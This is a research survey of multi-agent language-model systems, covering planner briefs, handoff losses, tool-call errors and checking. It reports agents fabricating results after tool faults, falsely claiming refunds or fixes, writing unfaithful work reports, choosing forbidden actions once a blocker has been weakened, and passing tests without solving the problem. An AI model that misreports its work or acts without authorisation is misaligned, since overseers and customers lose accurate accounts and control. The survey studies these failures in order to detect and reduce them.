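Some systems have more than two levels. Raemon's essay about companies, *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, argues that each added level makes the pursuit of proxies worse. In Raemon's account, a chief executive can see whether the company makes money, and a worker can see whether the widgets work. A middle manager sees neither directly and wins promotion by looking good to a superior who has only rough measures to go on. With three layers of middle management, those in the middle layer deal only with other managers. People who rise by looking good then promote others like themselves, which reinforces the problem.

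Losses that compound across layers are much larger than losses that only add. Three layers that each lose 10 points of value lose 30 in total, but if the first loses 10 and each later layer loses twice as much as the one before, the total is 70.

Raemon offers anecdotes in support and concedes that the arguments are "pretty abstract and handwavy". A follow-up by another writer, *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition*, conjectures that chains of AI systems could behave similarly, for example when one model screens job applications that another model wrote. It leaves open which of the original assumptions hold for AI. One commenter expects the problems of AI chains to be so different from those of human managers that studying them afresh would be better.

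That doubt seems justified, because the compounding in the company comes from hiring and promotion, and a frozen controller doesn't choose its successor. A closer parallel would be a chain in which each model learns only from ratings given by the model above it. The models in the middle would then learn nothing directly from the final outcome unless they also received a share of the task reward.

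Kulveit raises a more basic difficulty in *Hierarchical Agency*, which is that there is no good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. Such a theory would describe the parts and the whole as the same kind of object and allow them to have different beliefs and goals. A commenter offers a toy version, in which a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Two players can each meet this test while their joint behaviour fails it. A planner and controller with different rewards might be such a pair, each optimising its own reward while the system as a whole pursues no consistent goal. The commenter accepts that the question matters but is not fully convinced that hierarchy is the right framing.

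### Human feedback at both levels

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) prove that losses need not compound across two levels. They consider people who can judge only short pieces of work. In their example, a planner chooses the arguments of an essay and a controller writes each one out. If there are 20 arguments of 200 words each, a person can rate 200 words at a time instead of 4,000.

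The controller's reward is the person's score for the writing plus a bonus for ending in the commanded state. The bonus is at least twice the highest total score the whole essay could earn, so the controller never gains by missing the command. Among the routes that reach the commanded state, the one with the highest score earns the most reward. In the vase example, if people mark down the breakage, the controller earns more by taking the detour and would break the vase only if no other route reached the point.

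Yan and Lipton prove that the reward lost during learning, compared with the best possible hierarchy, is at most roughly the sum of the losses on the separate pieces, so lower-level mistakes add up rather than multiply. This counts against the idea that compounding is inevitable, but it doesn't refute Raemon's argument, because in the proof a person gives accurate feedback on every piece the controller produces. Raemon's middle managers lack that kind of contact with the work.

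Numerical scores for the short pieces are enough for this result, but comparisons between them may not be. Someone who picks the better of two drafts of the same argument doesn't show whether the essay should have made that argument, so people may also have to compare whole plans. They can judge a plan by how well the controller would carry it out now, or by how good it would be if the controller carried it out perfectly.

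Judging plans as if they were executed perfectly is easier, because people don't have to keep track of the controller's abilities, but it biases the planner's training while the controller is still poor. With *N* comparisons of short pieces, the part of the error that depends on the comparisons shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ when people judge plans by current performance, and $N^{-1/4}$ when they imagine perfect execution. Halving that part of the error takes four times as many comparisons in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second.

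The proofs assume that the controller can reach every commanded state, and they take as given the function that turns each of the planner's choices into a target state. Yan and Lipton note that the result is only as good as that function. If it supplies a bad target, the large bonus trains the controller to reach it, however much that lowers the scores people give along the way.

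## What one language model leaves out when it briefs another

When the planner and the controller are both language models, the command is a written brief. The planner may have read long instructions, questioned a customer and looked through files. It then starts a sub-agent with an empty conversation and sends it a few paragraphs. The planner has to choose what to include, and a sub-agent that sees only the brief may be unable to tell that something is missing. The format is rarely the obstacle, because written language can express far more than a goal code or a robot's short list of phrases.

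### From the full context to the brief

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models build AI agents for businesses. The planner interviews a simulated customer, explores the customer's data, and then gives the programming to a coding sub-agent. Each call to the sub-agent has two free-text fields, "task" and "context", and starts a new conversation. The sub-agent therefore has only what the planner wrote in that call and any files already in the workspace.

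In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce an agent that checks documents for breaches of company policy. The detail that mattered was the name of one data field:

1. According to the planner's own instructions, each attached document would arrive as an object with three fields, `file_type`, `file_name` and `file_data`. The document itself would be in `file_data`, in an encoded form.
2. The planner's brief mentioned an optional list of files and added, "The document text is whatever is in the input".
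3. The sub-agent had to guess the field's name. It wrote a program that looked for the text under `content`, `data` and `b64`, but never under `file_data`.
4. The finished agent never saw the contract it was supposed to check. It scored 0.37 out of 1.

In another build of the same agent, the brief told the sub-agent to decode the "file data", and the result scored 0.50. The brief omitted a detail that the planner already had, and the sub-agent wrote reasonable code given that brief.

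### Never sent, never obtained, or mishandled

A planner can also fail to pass on a customer's answers or the rules of the business, but such losses are hard to count because they can be partial or hidden in a paraphrase. A field name is easier to check, since it either appears in the text or doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues therefore searched 292 builds by seven models for failures over the names of input and output fields, and sorted them by cause:

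| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The planner had the name but never sent it | 29 |
| The planner never obtained the name | 19 |
| The sub-agent received the name and still made a mistake | 6 |

Handoff losses of this kind affected 9.9% of all builds. They could occur only in the three tasks with attachments, where the rate was 23.0%. In the policy-checking task, 24 of 42 builds lost the field name. In a task about recorded customer calls, only 1 of 42 did, probably because that task's description mentions `file_data`.

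The true rate of handoff loss is higher than 9.9%. If the planner sent the field name only after the sub-agent had written the code, the audit counted the failure as the sub-agent's mistake. The audit also covered only field names, not other kinds of context.

Policy-checking builds with a handoff loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. Some of this gap is probably due to differences between the models, because weaker models lost the name more often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 attachment builds each, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18. A strong planner can evidently write a complete brief without special help, at least for a detail this concrete.

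### When a requirement becomes a remark

A brief can mention a problem without making the sub-agent act on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this with blockers, which are unmet conditions that forbid an action until someone resolves them. In one scenario, a company wants to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline. Policy requires a security review first, but the approval is missing, so the correct next step is to request it.

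In each episode, a reviewer model read the full record to identify the blocker. A separate model call then wrote the handoff, and another, the executor, chose an action from a fixed list. The executor saw the goal, the handoff and notes about pressures such as the deadline, but not the policy record. The reviewer correctly identified the blocker in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, and the permissions never changed, so the researchers could compare handoffs without missed blockers or changing permissions affecting the results.

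In the control episodes, the handoff passed on the blocker directly, with an instruction to stop, the missing condition, the authority who could resolve it, and a permitted alternative. All 336 control handoffs preserved the blocker, and no executor chose a forbidden action. The other episodes weakened it in five ways:

| Type of handoff | What happens to the requirement | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
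|---|---|---|---|
| Compression through several summaries | The stop instruction, authority or alternative drops out | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | The text gets shorter under the same headings | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan assimilation | The blocker becomes an adjustment to work already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence | Repeated claims of low risk absorb the objection | 76.4% | 33.3% |
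| Ownership deferral | A named authority's duty becomes an optional check for the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | A past approval or exception replaces the missing one | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Direct control | It stays in force | 0% | 0% |

Simpler versions of plan assimilation and convergence, which added only a deadline or an apparent consensus, weakened about 35% of blockers. In the vendor scenario, the handoff still mentioned the security review but described it as a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing but chose to send the summary anyway.

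Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, the models weakened between 16.2% (Qwen3.5-397B) and 70.4% (DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning) of blockers. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek weakened slightly fewer blockers (64.8%) but chose forbidden actions more often (58.3%, up from 43.1%). GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action. In a smaller check on other models, GPT-5.4 without reasoning weakened only 2.9%.

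Sun, Wang and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs in several ways to find out which words mattered. Without repairs, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Restoring only the missing condition, such as the fact that approval was still outstanding, reduced this to 73.4%. Restoring only the stop instruction reduced it to zero. The executors could follow a clear order to stop, but they mostly didn't infer from the condition that they should stop.

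A second remedy left the handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for authorisation before acting. In a set of 64 handoffs, each tested twice, this cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still had a weakened or missing blocker. As with the robots, looking only at outcomes can miss a bad handoff. If the executor passes the same document to another agent without the check, that agent gets the same bad information.

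The experiment establishes that a model can find a requirement and the system can still lose it in the next message, but these rates don't show how often ordinary workflows lose their blockers. The scenarios were synthetic, and the conditions deliberately introduced pressures such as a deadline or an apparent consensus. The executor's standard instructions also told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so a change of wording was more dangerous than it might be with a sub-agent more likely to question the handoff.

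### Material for the wrong role

Planners also send too much. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 33 commercial models brief small teams of agents with two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer. Each of the 110 scenarios contained 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. The model had to give every role exactly the pieces it needed, either by listing the pieces by number or by writing the prompts. One piece in each scenario was a distraction, such as advice on formatting prompts, which might help the planner but not a sub-agent.

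An answer passed only if every role received everything it needed and nothing extra. On average, the models passed 17.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 62.0%, and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 42.7%. These results look worse than the individual prompts were, because one missing or extra piece for any role fails the whole answer. In the listing task, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied 95.3% of the pieces that roles needed, and 94.3% of the pieces it sent were in the right place, yet it passed only 17.7% of the time.

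In the listing task, the average model sent about 2.2 pieces of information per scenario to roles that should not have received them. GPT-5.5 sent about one in every two scenarios. Some of these leaks would only distract the sub-agent, but others could defeat the purpose of separate roles. For example, if a planner sends the tester's private tests to the coder, the coder can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Planners also mixed up which agents should write the plan file and which should write the solution file.

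Planners also often left out shared background. Reviewers lacked it in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on the team's structure. A planner may treat the background as relevant only to the main worker, although a reviewer also needs it to judge the work. Another mistake was putting the instruction to read a file inside that file, where the sub-agent would see it too late.

Sun, Ren and colleagues scored the prompts without running the sub-agents, so these results don't show how many errors would have ruined the work. The score for written prompts depends on matching distinctive phrases, so a good paraphrase can be marked wrong, though the score agreed with human labels in 712 of 716 checks. The listing task avoids that problem and was still hard for most models. Asking three smaller models to write down who needed what before they wrote the prompts did not raise their pass rates.

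### Forms, files and full context

A form with fixed fields protects details that its designer knew would matter. In the blocker experiment, compression that kept the fields weakened 27.8% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions, while compression through several summaries weakened 97.2%. A model still has to fill in the form correctly, and a form for approvals has no place for a detail like `file_data`. Sun, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other information, such as a commitment or an unresolved dependency, would need different fields.

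A shared file can preserve exact wording because the planner doesn't have to paraphrase it. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their coding sub-agent the interface specification through such a file. They also tested three of the models in coding programs made by the models' own developers, where the agent that wrote the code could read the specification file itself. None of the 54 builds failed to read attachments. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the file, though, because those programs also had no handoff.

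Agents that start with no memory of earlier work can also get their briefing from files. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each new session relied on instruction and progress files in the shared project. The agents have to keep such files up to date and spend time reading them, and a file the whole team can read is a poor place for private tests.

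A planner that passes on its entire context doesn't choose what to omit. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some idea of how much splitting information can harm decisions. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split between them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These agents were equals discussing a decision, so the figures measure failures to share and to listen, not the quality of a planner's brief.

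Sub-agents given the full context must each process all of it, including material irrelevant to their roles, and they can again see the private tests. Full context may also weaken the planner's control. Robot controllers that could see the user's original request often succeeded without using the planner's command, and a sub-agent with the whole conversation could likewise work from its own reading of the task. This would help when the brief is wrong but cause trouble when the planner has a good reason for a narrower instruction.

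The best format therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. An interface specification should go to the sub-agent word for word, and a blocker should include an explicit instruction to stop. Background can be shared more freely, but private tests need an enforced boundary, such as a file that the coder cannot open.

### Briefing a thousand agents

Large teams rely less on long individual briefs than one might expect. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team received 60 statements to prove, each with a one-line description. It also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, the necessary definitions and 47 results from an earlier project.

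One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. Under the prompt, the lead was to divide up the work, and the helpers were to expect assignments and ask the lead if a task was unclear. A helper could therefore make up for a bad brief by asking, but only if it noticed that something was missing. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database, and submitted their proofs to a shared code repository.

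The shared record seems important because agents lost track of the project in early attempts at the previous proof. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements its proof required and showing which ones were ready to work on. With it, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The 1,000-agent team, which used a newer model, managed with a general-purpose database instead.

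Short briefs are unusually safe in mathematics. The statements are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a helper that misunderstands a one-line description can still read the exact statement, and the checker rejects its proof if it is wrong. When a planner asks a sub-agent to send a summary to a vendor, there is no exact statement of what the planner meant and no automatic test of whether the sub-agent understood it. Martin and colleagues also did not compare different ways of briefing the team, so the team's success doesn't show that a lead and a database are the best arrangement.

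### Sending internal states instead of text

Some researchers have one model pass another its key-value cache instead of a written brief. This cache holds two vectors from each layer for every token, or word fragment, the model has read, and the model uses it whenever it produces another token. Passing the cache means the sender doesn't have to put its results into words. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of such methods, that a text message of limited length may leave out the sender's uncertainty and the alternatives it considered.

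Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to combine the caches of two different models. At each layer *n*, the receiver's cache $C_n$ becomes

$$C_n' = C_n + F_n(C_n, S_n)$$

where $S_n$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer and $F_n$ is the trained network, which includes a gate that can block the addition. The two language models themselves stay frozen. Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was about 3% to 5% higher than with text messages, and the exchange was 2.5 times as fast. In one pair of small models, writing the text message alone took 1.3 seconds, while the whole exchange by cache took less than half a second.

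Both models in these tests were given the question, unlike a sub-agent that depends on its brief. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) instead trained a converter to send a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments with different contexts, it improved exact-match accuracy by 23% and was 8.5 times faster than text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that when the receiver had not seen the context, another cache method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

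Higher scores don't prove that the receiver uses the particular information in the cache. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether it does by replacing one question's cache with another's and changing nothing else. The experiments on robots' latent codes did not include this kind of swap.

In the first tests, the receiver needed information that only the sender had. The sender read four invented facts pairing names with code words, and the receiver saw only a four-way multiple-choice question about them. In the main test, the receiver answered every question correctly when given the right cache. With a cache containing irrelevant facts, it answered about a quarter correctly, the rate expected from guessing. With a cache from another question, it usually gave the answer that fitted that question's facts. This is strong evidence that a cache can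 carry specific information and that the receiver acts on it.

On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could answer without help, the correct cache helped little more than one from a different question. On a set of medical questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but swapping in another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a cache of the usual form but made little use of the sender's information about the specific question. Across the main family of models, any advantage from the correct cache was smaller than the 2.8-point gain over text originally reported for the system.

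How much information gets through also depends on the method. In the test with invented facts, LatentMAS, which passes the full cache between copies of the same model, transferred the information almost perfectly. KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, transferred part of it. The released version of Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer of the specific facts, but its builders designed it for models that share a context.

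Unlike a written brief, a cache works only between compatible models or with a trained converter, and a person can't read it. In the vendor scenario, a supervisor could spot the word "formality" in the written handoff and stop the summary from going out. A cache might preserve the original requirement better, or it might weaken it in the same way without leaving a visible trace. The experiments measured whether receivers answered questions correctly, but they didn't test whether a receiver would respect a blocker.

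## Tool calls and the reports that come back

A tool call has a stricter form than a written brief. The planner names a tool and fills in its arguments, and a program runs the tool and returns the result. The pattern goes back to two systems from 2023: Toolformer, a language model that learned where to insert such calls into its text, and HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT passed parts of a task to other models. An ordinary tool is a controller with no discretion, so it does what the arguments specify even if the planner meant something else.

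### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant to refund a broken $40 kettle. She ordered the kettle last week and a lamp yesterday, and paid for both by card. The planner intends her to get $40 back on her card.

1. **Choice of tool.** The planner picks the refund tool, which is correct.
2. **Arguments.** It fills in an order number, an amount and a destination.
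3. **Format check.** A program compares the call with the tool's schema, which lists the permitted fields and types of value.
4. **Execution.** The payment system makes the refund.
5. **Result.** The tool returns "status: ok, refunded: 40".
6. **Interpretation.** The planner tells the customer that her $40 is on its way.

Every argument passes the check, and every argument is wrong:

| Argument | Format rule | Value sent | Effect |
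|---|---|---|---|
| Order | An existing order number | 5102 | Refunds the lamp, which came first in the list |
| Amount | A whole number above zero | 40 | Refunds 40 cents, because the tool counts in cents |
| Destination | "card" or "credit" | "credit" | Pays in shop credit |

The customer receives 40 cents of credit for a lamp she wanted to keep. The result the tool returns is accurate, but the planner reads 40 as dollars, so it has no reason to check again.

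The checks in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) are typical. They confirm that the tool exists, the required arguments are present under the right names, and each value has the right type. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a model can give one tool the arguments meant for another, and that no schema check will catch the mistake if the arguments happen to fit. A better schema could rename the amount field "amount in cents", but it couldn't rule out order 5102, because that would be the right order in another conversation.

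### How often the arguments are wrong

Most failed tool calls are in the correct format. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the failed calls of seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema. The others had values that fit the schema but were wrong.

Their benchmark, ParamBench, specifies the right tool in advance and tests only the arguments. It contains 1,022 tasks built around 81 tools for managing cloud networks. In one task, a user wants a database's performance figures from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The tool takes times in UTC, so the correct start is 19:00 the previous day. A start time of 03:00 would pass the format check but fetch data for the wrong six hours. The model also has to copy the database's identifier from an earlier result and work out from the user's complaint which three measurements to request.

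With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 filled in every field correctly in 41.3% of the test tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.5%. When each field was scored separately, both got about 80% of fields right, so a typical failed call was mostly right. On two of the easier benchmarks, the same models got 80% to 84% of whole calls right. Exact matching is harsh because a call that adds a harmless optional field counts as a failure.

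Wrong values in tool calls can often be detected from the model's internal activity. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity just before a model wrote each value, and it separated right values from wrong ones almost perfectly. When they used it to choose among several candidate calls, a small fine-tuned model's score on ParamBench rose from 28.7% to 33.1%. The classifier worked much less well on other datasets, so each domain needs its own.

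*Agent Seer* (2026) scores the choice of tool and the arguments separately. In a set of automatically generated scenarios, the choice of tool was correct 77% of the time, but the arguments were fully correct only 42%. Inaccurate values were the main fault in 223 of the 360 records with faulty arguments.

Models also invent values. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant whose tools accepted any text as an identifier. Over 72 calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. When someone asked about defects at a bonding station, the model invented a plausible name for the station, the database returned no matching rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. A fixed list of real identifiers would have blocked the invented name, but it wouldn't stop a model from choosing the wrong station.

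### Tools that fail without an error

An empty result is ambiguous, and a partial result can be worse because it looks complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail in a chosen way. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted that it had no result or gave no answer. The 2,100 runs covered nine faults, including these four:

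| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, it didn't change the output, so the 38.3% is probably an underestimate. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four agents, still fabricated answers in 27.2% of the partial-data runs.

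The agents rarely checked bad data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed output, they repeated the faulty call at most once. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced partial data with a plain refusal at the same point in the task, the fabrication rate fell from 35.2% to 16.0%.

Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication after a refusal but not after partial data, probably because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing. A monitor that compared final answers with the tools' outputs did more, cutting fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall. It helped less with partial data, where the rate fell only to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows still agrees with the rows the agent received.

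### Searching alone or through sub-agents

When the tool is another language model, it returns a written report, and the planner receives only what the sub-agent includes. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects web searches. They asked four models for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Half of the comparisons used facts from before the models' training data ended, and half used later facts.

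A single agent searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, a planner had to send each item to a sub-agent that could search. Under optional delegation, the planner could also answer from memory. The planner and sub-agents were copies of the same model, and the planner received only each sub-agent's final answer. These are the average accuracies:

| Set-up | Earlier facts | Later facts |
|---|---|---|
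| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10, while optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in 7. The delegating systems could make more searches in total, though each sub-agent could make only two.

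Planners can omit details from a brief, but in some tasks they also added false ones. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified a medium, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for the 2026 books. Single agents also made wrong guesses in their searches, but they could compare the results with the original question.

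Information was also lost when sub-agents reported back to the planner. Websites blocked 13% of single agents' page visits and 17% to 20% of sub-agents' visits. On the affected items, single agents answered 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source. In one growth-rate task, the planner told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the planner kept sending requests that were blocked too. However, the blocked items may have differed in difficulty between set-ups, so the gap in accuracy is only suggestive.

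Stojanovska and colleagues tested the effect of missing error reports directly by telling sub-agents to report every page they couldn't open. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates rose from 43% to 51% when delegation was optional and from 35% to 44% when it was forced, still far below the 89% it achieved alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell by 8 to 9 points. Missing error reports can therefore explain only part of the accuracy lost through delegation, at least with these models.

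Planners also sometimes rejected correct answers. When one sub-agent reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the planner reasoned, "I think 'A Gathering of Shadows' was published in 2022 [...]. Subagent is wrong." Planners challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. They sent the task out again after 6.4% of correct answers about earlier facts and 8.8% of those about later facts, which mostly wastes effort.

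Delegation did help in some cases. Qwen3-30B, the smaller of the two open models, did better under forced delegation in six of its eight conditions, by up to 25 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated older products correctly 89% of the time under forced delegation, compared with 73% alone. The largest losses came when GPT-5, which searched well on its own, had to brief sub-agents about recent facts. Letting the planner choose when to delegate didn't reliably fix the problem, partly because the planner answered 21% of items from memory.

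Each request contained at most five short, independent questions, so a single agent had little trouble keeping track of everything. The main advantage of delegation, a shorter context for each model, therefore hardly mattered. The results are evidence against delegating small lookups by default, but they don't show whether a week's research should be split among several agents.

### Reports of success that the records contradict

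Sub-agents can also report work they never did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the databases they were supposed to change. In one example, an airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no such refund. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 failed, and the agent clearly claimed success in 616 of those.

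In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failures ended with a false claim of success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, 3% did. This suggests that false claims are rarer when someone else can see the outcome, but telecom was the only such domain, and it also differed from airline and retail in other ways.

A second model reading the transcript is a weak substitute. Given one true success and one false one, the best of five judge models would rate the false one more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

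*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 coding agents' reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That figure includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may still have been true. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The agent had made the change, but the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table, and the user found out only after restarting the server.

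In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agents that controlled robots by writing code also claimed success on 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that one model achieved its goal in 399 episodes but never reported this in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. A planner waiting for that report might order the same job twice.

### Classifying failures between agents

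Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, the best-known classification of these failures, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They built it by closely reading 150 records of agents working together, then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the groups' shares of failures as 44.2% for faults in the system's design, 32.3% for misalignment between agents, and 23.5% for missing or faulty verification.

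MAST mostly describes agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. In both settings, an agent sometimes delegates work and then doesn't use what comes back. Changes in the scope of the task become a more acute problem when the agents work for different people. These classifications help engineers decide where to look, but the percentages are shares of observed failures, so they don't show how likely any one handoff is to fail.

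### Ten handoffs in a row

Suppose a job passes through ten handoffs, and each preserves the planner's intention 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody checks anything, the chance that all ten are faithful is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

Now add a check after each handoff. It catches an unfaithful handoff with probability *c* and wrongly rejects a faithful one with probability *f*. After a rejection, the system tries once more and accepts the second attempt. If *p* is the original chance of a faithful handoff, the new chance is

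$$p' = p + p(1-p)(c-f)$$

| Errors caught | Good handoffs rejected | Each handoff faithful | All ten faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 95.0% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 10% | 98.3% | 84% |
| 80% | 0% | 98.8% | 89% |
| 100% | 0% | 99.8% | 98% |

The benefit depends on *c* − *f*, so a check that rejects good and bad work equally often adds nothing. Advani's judge models came close to this, so they are poor checks for a chain. Measuring the result works better. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested agents that design mechanical parts by writing code. The agents claimed to have finished in 98% of attempts, and 14.1% of all attempts were wrong with no visible sign. Making the agents measure each part before claiming completion cut these silent failures to 3.2%. Claims from a pipeline with a separate checker were equally accurate but covered fewer attempts,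 and the pipeline didn't produce more correct parts.

Real errors aren't independent, because some jobs are harder than others. If handoffs are 99% faithful in nine jobs out of ten and 59% faithful in the tenth, the average is still 95%, but about 81% of jobs now get through all ten handoffs, because the errors cluster in the hard jobs. Checks also help less than the table suggests. Even a perfect check with one retry raises the figure only to about 91%, compared with 98% for independent errors, because a second attempt at a hard job often fails too.

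Retries also don't help when the same cause produces the same error every time. Retrying won't restore a truncated file, and a planner that mistakes a new novel for a song will probably mislead the next sub-agent too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples reduce random errors but may not reduce an error the samples share, and that several agents may make the same mistake.

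An early error can also cause later ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, and the chain ended with a confident estimate. But a later agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If we know only that each handoff is faithful 95% of the time, the share of jobs with ten faithful handoffs could be anywhere from 50%, if no job has more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same jobs.

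A useful check therefore needs evidence from outside the report, such as the shop's payment records. Checking everything would cancel much of the saving from delegation, so builders have to choose what to check. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the planner is instructed to verify details in a sub-agent's report when its next decision depends on them.

Checking each handoff can still miss a failure of the whole job. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when each one works as designed. Suppose one sub-agent refunds the $40 to the customer's card while another sends her a replacement kettle. Both calls have the right arguments and both reports are true, but the shop has compensated her twice.

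## Guarantees and checks during execution

Control theory offers a stronger assurance for moving machines such as drones, which can't undo a collision. Before the machine moves, engineers prove a tracking error bound, which is a limit on how far the controller can stray from the plan. The planner then keeps the planned path at least that far from every obstacle.

### A chase between the plan and the machine

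Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, computed such a bound for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their method has five steps:

1. **Write two models.** The planning model is a point that moves at up to a set speed and can change direction at once, which makes planning fast. The tracking model describes the real machine, including its inertia and wind up to a known strength.
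2. **Subtract one from the other.** The relative state *r* describes where the machine is, and how it is moving, as seen from the moving plan.
3. **Set up a chase.** The controller tries to keep the gap small, while the planner and the wind try to widen it. Real planners don't try to escape their controllers, but a bound that holds against one that does will hold for every path.
4. **Solve the chase.** The solution gives, for every relative state, the largest gap that can ever occur if both sides play as well as possible:

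$$V(r)=\sup_{\text{planner, wind}}\ \inf_{\text{controller}}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(r(t))$$

Here ℓ is the size of the gap, and the smallest value of *V* is the tracking error bound, which is the smallest error the controller can guarantee. During flight, the computer enlarges each obstacle it detects by this bound, and the planner finds a path around the enlarged obstacles. Any controller may fly the machine while the gap is well below the bound. When the gap reaches the bound, a safety controller takes over, using moves computed before the flight.

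The first four steps don't depend on the map, so engineers can finish them before the flight. In the air, the safety controller only has to look up its next move in a table.

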